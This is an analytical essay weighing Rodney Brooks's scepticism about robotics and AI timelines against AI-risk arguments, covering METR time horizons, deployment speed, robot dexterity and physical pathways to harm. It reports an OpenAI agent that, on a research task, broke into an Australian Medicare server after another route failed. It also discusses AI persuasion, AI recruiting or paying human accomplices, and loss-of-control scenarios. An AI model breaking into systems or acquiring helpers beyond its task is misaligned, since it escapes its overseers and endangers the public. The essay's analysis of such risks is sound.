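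The horizons are approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon reported as 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. It was therefore much easier for AI developers to raise the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

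A roboticist would object most to the 50% success rate. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

0.5^(*t*/27)

and the longest task it can handle depends heavily on how often it has to succeed.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
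| 99.999999% | 1.4 thousandths of a second |

The last row is Koopman's standard for life-critical systems, 99.999999%. METR fits a different curve to its data, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show how two people can disagree completely about how capable the same model is.

How reliable a machine must be depends on the consequences of failure. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed must not drop her once, whereas an agent trying to break into a computer system can fail many times and still get in. The roboticists' standard is therefore right for deciding whether a machine can do useful work, but it leads people to underestimate the harm a machine can do when its failures have little consequence and nobody stops it after the first.

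### Exponentials that stop

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If the trend continues, the longest horizon will be about 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Brooks uses the iPod to show how such extrapolations can fail. In 2003 an iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes of music. That figure doubled every year, reaching 160 gigabytes in 2007, and Brooks used to show the numbers to research sponsors and ask what people would do with all that memory. Another ten years of doubling would have produced an iPod with about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best one on sale in 2017 had 128.

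The doubling stopped because 160 gigabytes was enough for any reasonable person's music collection. Brooks writes that an exponential trend can also fail because it reaches a physical limit or because it was never really exponential.

Saturated demand is the least likely of these to stop AI soon, since companies do not run out of uses for skilled work the way people run out of songs. A physical limit is more plausible, because developers have relied on ever more chips and electricity. In 2017 Brooks placed AI in the last category. He regarded the success of deep learning as an isolated event, thirty years in the making, and pointed out that no law governs how often such events occur. That was reasonable at the time, but progress since then has been surprisingly regular. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that software horizons doubled a little less than twice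 a year from 2019 through 2025.

Cotra's forecast is a reason to be cautious about the numbers. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and she thought she had been much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had since changed the tasks.

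Brooks's argument is stronger for machines that move things. Computer chips improved exponentially because the electric charge in a memory cell only has to represent a yes or a no, so engineers could keep halving the number of electrons without changing the stored value. A robot arm needs the same force to lift a suitcase however well it is designed. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's estimate that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be for such work, so shrinking them might eventually cut their cost to a quarter. That is only two halvings, while METR's time horizons double twice in about seven months.

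Physics limits how cheap a robot's body can become, but better software could make the same body far more useful. Industrial arms are already strong and precise enough for many jobs they cannot yet do.

### From Munich to San Francisco

Brooks's favourite evidence that hardware progresses slowly is the self-driving car. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Many people did not see such cars as practical until a US military research contest twenty years later, in 2007. Brooks first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By August 2026, when he published *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Waymo had a licence to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. He had taken one the night before, and it let him out somewhere other than his house even though he spent more than 20 minutes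 on the line with customer support.

In 2017 Brooks guessed that real deployment might come four, five or six decades after the Munich drive, or between 2027 and 2047. That guess looks good. Waymo's injury record is impressive, but its fleet is tiny compared with the number of cars in the country. In his mid-2026 review, Brooks expected the company to reach ten major US cities by the end of the year, and noted that it had taken its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents.

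Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | His example |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Artificial neurons date from 1943, and deep learning took over image labelling in 2012 |
| An idea becomes fashionable | Very little time | Advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year |
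| A working product comes into mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, container shipping |

Rodney Brooks once advised Aaron Edsinger, a graduate student who wanted to start a robot company, by comparing the whole job to a page of squared paper. A finished dissertation filled one square, and the others were reliability, manufacturing and deployment. Edsinger recalls the advice in a Deccan Herald profile of Brooks.

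A reader of the August essay asked whether these periods were getting shorter. Brooks answered that everyone in his examples had also believed that "this time is different", and that all had been wrong. The history is good evidence against anyone who expects robots to transform the economy in two years. But Brooks chose the examples, and his own records contain exceptions. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, growth that Brooks admits he did not foresee. Germany fired 3,172 armed V-2 rockets in the last eight months of the war in Europe. Brooks accepts that a war can speed up deployment, and governments that believe they are in an AI race may behave as if they were at war. ChatGPT is an exception in software, since it gained hundreds of millions of users in less than three years, although Brooks could fairly reply that using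 a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one.

Investors can use these time scales to estimate when a technology is likely to become profitable. The time scales are less useful for predicting harm, because a system can do damage while still in the laboratory if the laboratory has an internet connection.

### Hands

Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, expects robot hands that people can buy and use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". A person can reach into a bag, find the keys by touch, separate them from the coins and turn the right one towards the lock without looking. Robot companies mostly hope to teach such skills by training neural networks on large amounts of video, the approach that worked for language and images. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that this will fail despite the billions investors may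 be spending on it. Video does not capture what the fingers feel, and people have never developed a way to record and store touch as they have for speech and pictures.

Other roboticists answer that they can add touch sensors or collect data from remotely operated robots, though it is unclear whether either will be cheap enough. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, objects in the Deccan Herald profile that a general-purpose robot can be valuable without human-level dexterity.

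Walking makes a robot harder to stop safely. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but a humanoid needs power to keep its balance, so pressing the button could bring it down on the person who pressed it. Rodney Brooks will not stand within three feet of a walking humanoid. Lighter robots do less damage when they fall, but they are too weak to help an elderly person out of bed.

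The evidence up to the middle of 2026 supports Brooks. He reported then that nobody had demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around an ordinary American home with its steps and clutter, or one that could repeatedly do even one of the main jobs in caring for the elderly, such as helping somebody wash. He says the homes in the companies' films are sets with wide, clear walkways. Brooks is not a neutral judge, because he was marking his own predictions and his current company sells wheeled carts for warehouses. The manufacturers are more credible on this point because they have good reason to disagree with him. In December 2025 several of them told the Wall Street Journal that the industry was overhyped, and Velagapudi said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid that "does useful work".

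One year is a small part of a forecast that runs to 2036, and Brooks made the forecast harder to disprove by allowing that dexterity "may improve markedly" and still be pathetic. His 2018 forecast is easier to test. He predicted that dexterous hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040.

A risk researcher would reply that all these dates assume people will do the research at the usual speed. There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up software research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for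 most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Robotics has delays that faster thinking does not remove. One of the robots from Brooks's former company stopped work at an Oregon factory in late 2025 after running for 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous use. Engineers can test many copies of a new joint at once and wear them out faster than normal use would, but they still have to build the joints and wait. AI could shorten the design work from a year to a day, but most of the waiting would remain.

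### How much harm needs a body

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the event from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a health research institute and failed. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. It read some of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

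OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later. The agent was not a product, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation.

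This is a small but real example of what risk researchers expect. Nobody gave the agent a means of entry, and when one route failed it found another. The decades that Brooks expects deployment to take did not protect anyone, because other people had already deployed the network. But reading files on a statistics server injured nobody, and a great many steps separate it from a catastrophe.

Brooks argues that one of those steps, from data to machinery, is difficult. Most factories run on programmable logic controllers, industrial computers introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays, and engineers still program them as if they were relays. He has seen factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990. Individual cables often connect one machine to another, so an intruder has no open network to explore, and consultants and electricians can take weeks to change what a production line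 does. He therefore calls the idea of an AI system commandeering the world's factories to make paperclips "a nutty fantasy".

A factory is hard to commandeer but easier to break. Stuxnet attacked industrial control equipment and destroyed centrifuges without repurposing them. The people who wrote it had detailed knowledge of one plant, though, and an AI system would need the same knowledge of each of its targets. Old and idiosyncratic equipment makes it harder to do the same damage everywhere at once.

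An AI system could also act through people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter more than the debates because people acted rather than just reporting a change of mind, although giving money to a cause is very different from betraying an employer.

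Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This is reassuring about an AI system that tries to shift a whole population's views unnoticed, since the method that worked was one people can see.

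A small average effect on people's opinions is less reassuring if an AI system needs only one accomplice. If one person in 1,000 would agree to a harmful request, asking 10,000 people would produce about ten accomplices, even if the average person's opinion did not change. The request would also reach about 9,990 people who refuse, and only a few of them would need to report it.

The simplest way for an AI to get physical help would often be to pay for it. When a passenger leaves a Waymo door open, the car cannot close it, so the company uses an app called Honk to offer somebody nearby around $20 to do so. Brooks mentions this to show how much human help the cars need, but it also shows that software can already get physical tasks done, in small pieces, through people who need not know much about the purpose of the work. People at Waymo set up and pay for this arrangement. An AI agent acting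 alone would not need a robot to do the same, but it would need money and would have to find workers who did not ask too many questions.

### Machines that need looking after

The engineers' best reply is that physical systems break down without maintenance, so an AI system that got rid of people would soon lose power. Brooks gives an example while making a different point. Staff at an air force base in Colorado constantly correct the orbits and clocks of GPS satellites. If they stopped, a driver's GPS would show the wrong road after a week or two and the wrong town after a couple of months. The American electricity grid, which powers data centres, uses GPS to keep its parts synchronised. Power lines also come down in storms and transformers fail, and someone has to drive out with a replacement that a factory made months earlier from parts shipped from several countries.

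A system capable of planning human extinction would presumably realise that it needed electricians, and it would have to wait for robots that could do their work. This makes a deliberate extinction in the near future much less plausible. Brooks's forecasts about robot hands and deployment would therefore also apply to the timing of such a catastrophe.

The argument has less force against other kinds of disaster. If a system does not plan ahead, the fact that it would eventually fail too does not protect its victims. Brooks writes that if GPS went away, people would be "cold, hungry, and quite possibly dead". He meant this as a tribute to the technology, but it also implies that an attacker could kill many people by disabling something they depend on, without having to keep anything running afterwards.

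An AI system could also depend on people without being controlled by them. Dictators depend on farmers for food and electricians for power, but this has mostly not given either group much say. If an AI system controlled enough money, information or weapons, people might maintain its power stations because it paid them, or because they needed the electricity too. In the passive route to loss of control, people do the physical work throughout while handing over the decisions.

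### Dates, and what intelligence can do

Much of this dispute is about dates. Brooks wrote in 2017 that people were most likely underestimating AI in the long run, and that the question was how long the long run is. According to the Deccan Herald profile, he now plans a book on why people will not create intelligence artificially for another 300 years. A risk researcher might say ten years, and the two could still agree about what such a machine would be able to do. Evidence about the pace of progress can narrow such a disagreement, and so far it has favoured Brooks on hardware and his opponents on software.

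The rest of the dispute does not depend on forecasts, and would remain even if both sides agreed on a date. Roboticists tend to think that intelligence is mostly for acting in the world, and that a system which has only handled text and code will keep making mistakes about how physical things behave. Risk researchers tend to think that such a system can plan to have people do the physical work it cannot do itself. Some observations would count against each view.

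| Observation | Who should change their mind |
|---|---|
| Robots do the housework for a year in a hundred ordinary homes, with no remote operators | Roboticists, about dates |
| Time horizons on companies' own work catch up with those on benchmarks | Roboticists, about whether current AI is competent or only performs well |
| In supervised trials, an agent with a budget and internet access gets strangers to build and run a physical device | Roboticists, about whether a problem-solver can find its own hands |
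| Agents keep failing such trials while their software horizons grow tenfold | Risk researchers, about the same thing |
| After several years of heavy use of AI in engineering, rewiring a production line still takes weeks | Risk researchers, about how fast AI could build up an industry of its own |
| Skilled AI agents repeatedly fail to damage realistic copies of a power grid's control system | Risk researchers, about harm through networks |

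Trials that give an agent a budget would be the most informative, because they test the disputed claim directly and a developer could run them now with something harmless, such as a weather station. A fair trial would have to let the agent choose its own suppliers and workers, and count how many of the people it approached became suspicious and told someone. Another video of a dancing humanoid should not change anyone's mind, nor should another benchmark record on tasks that a computer can grade.
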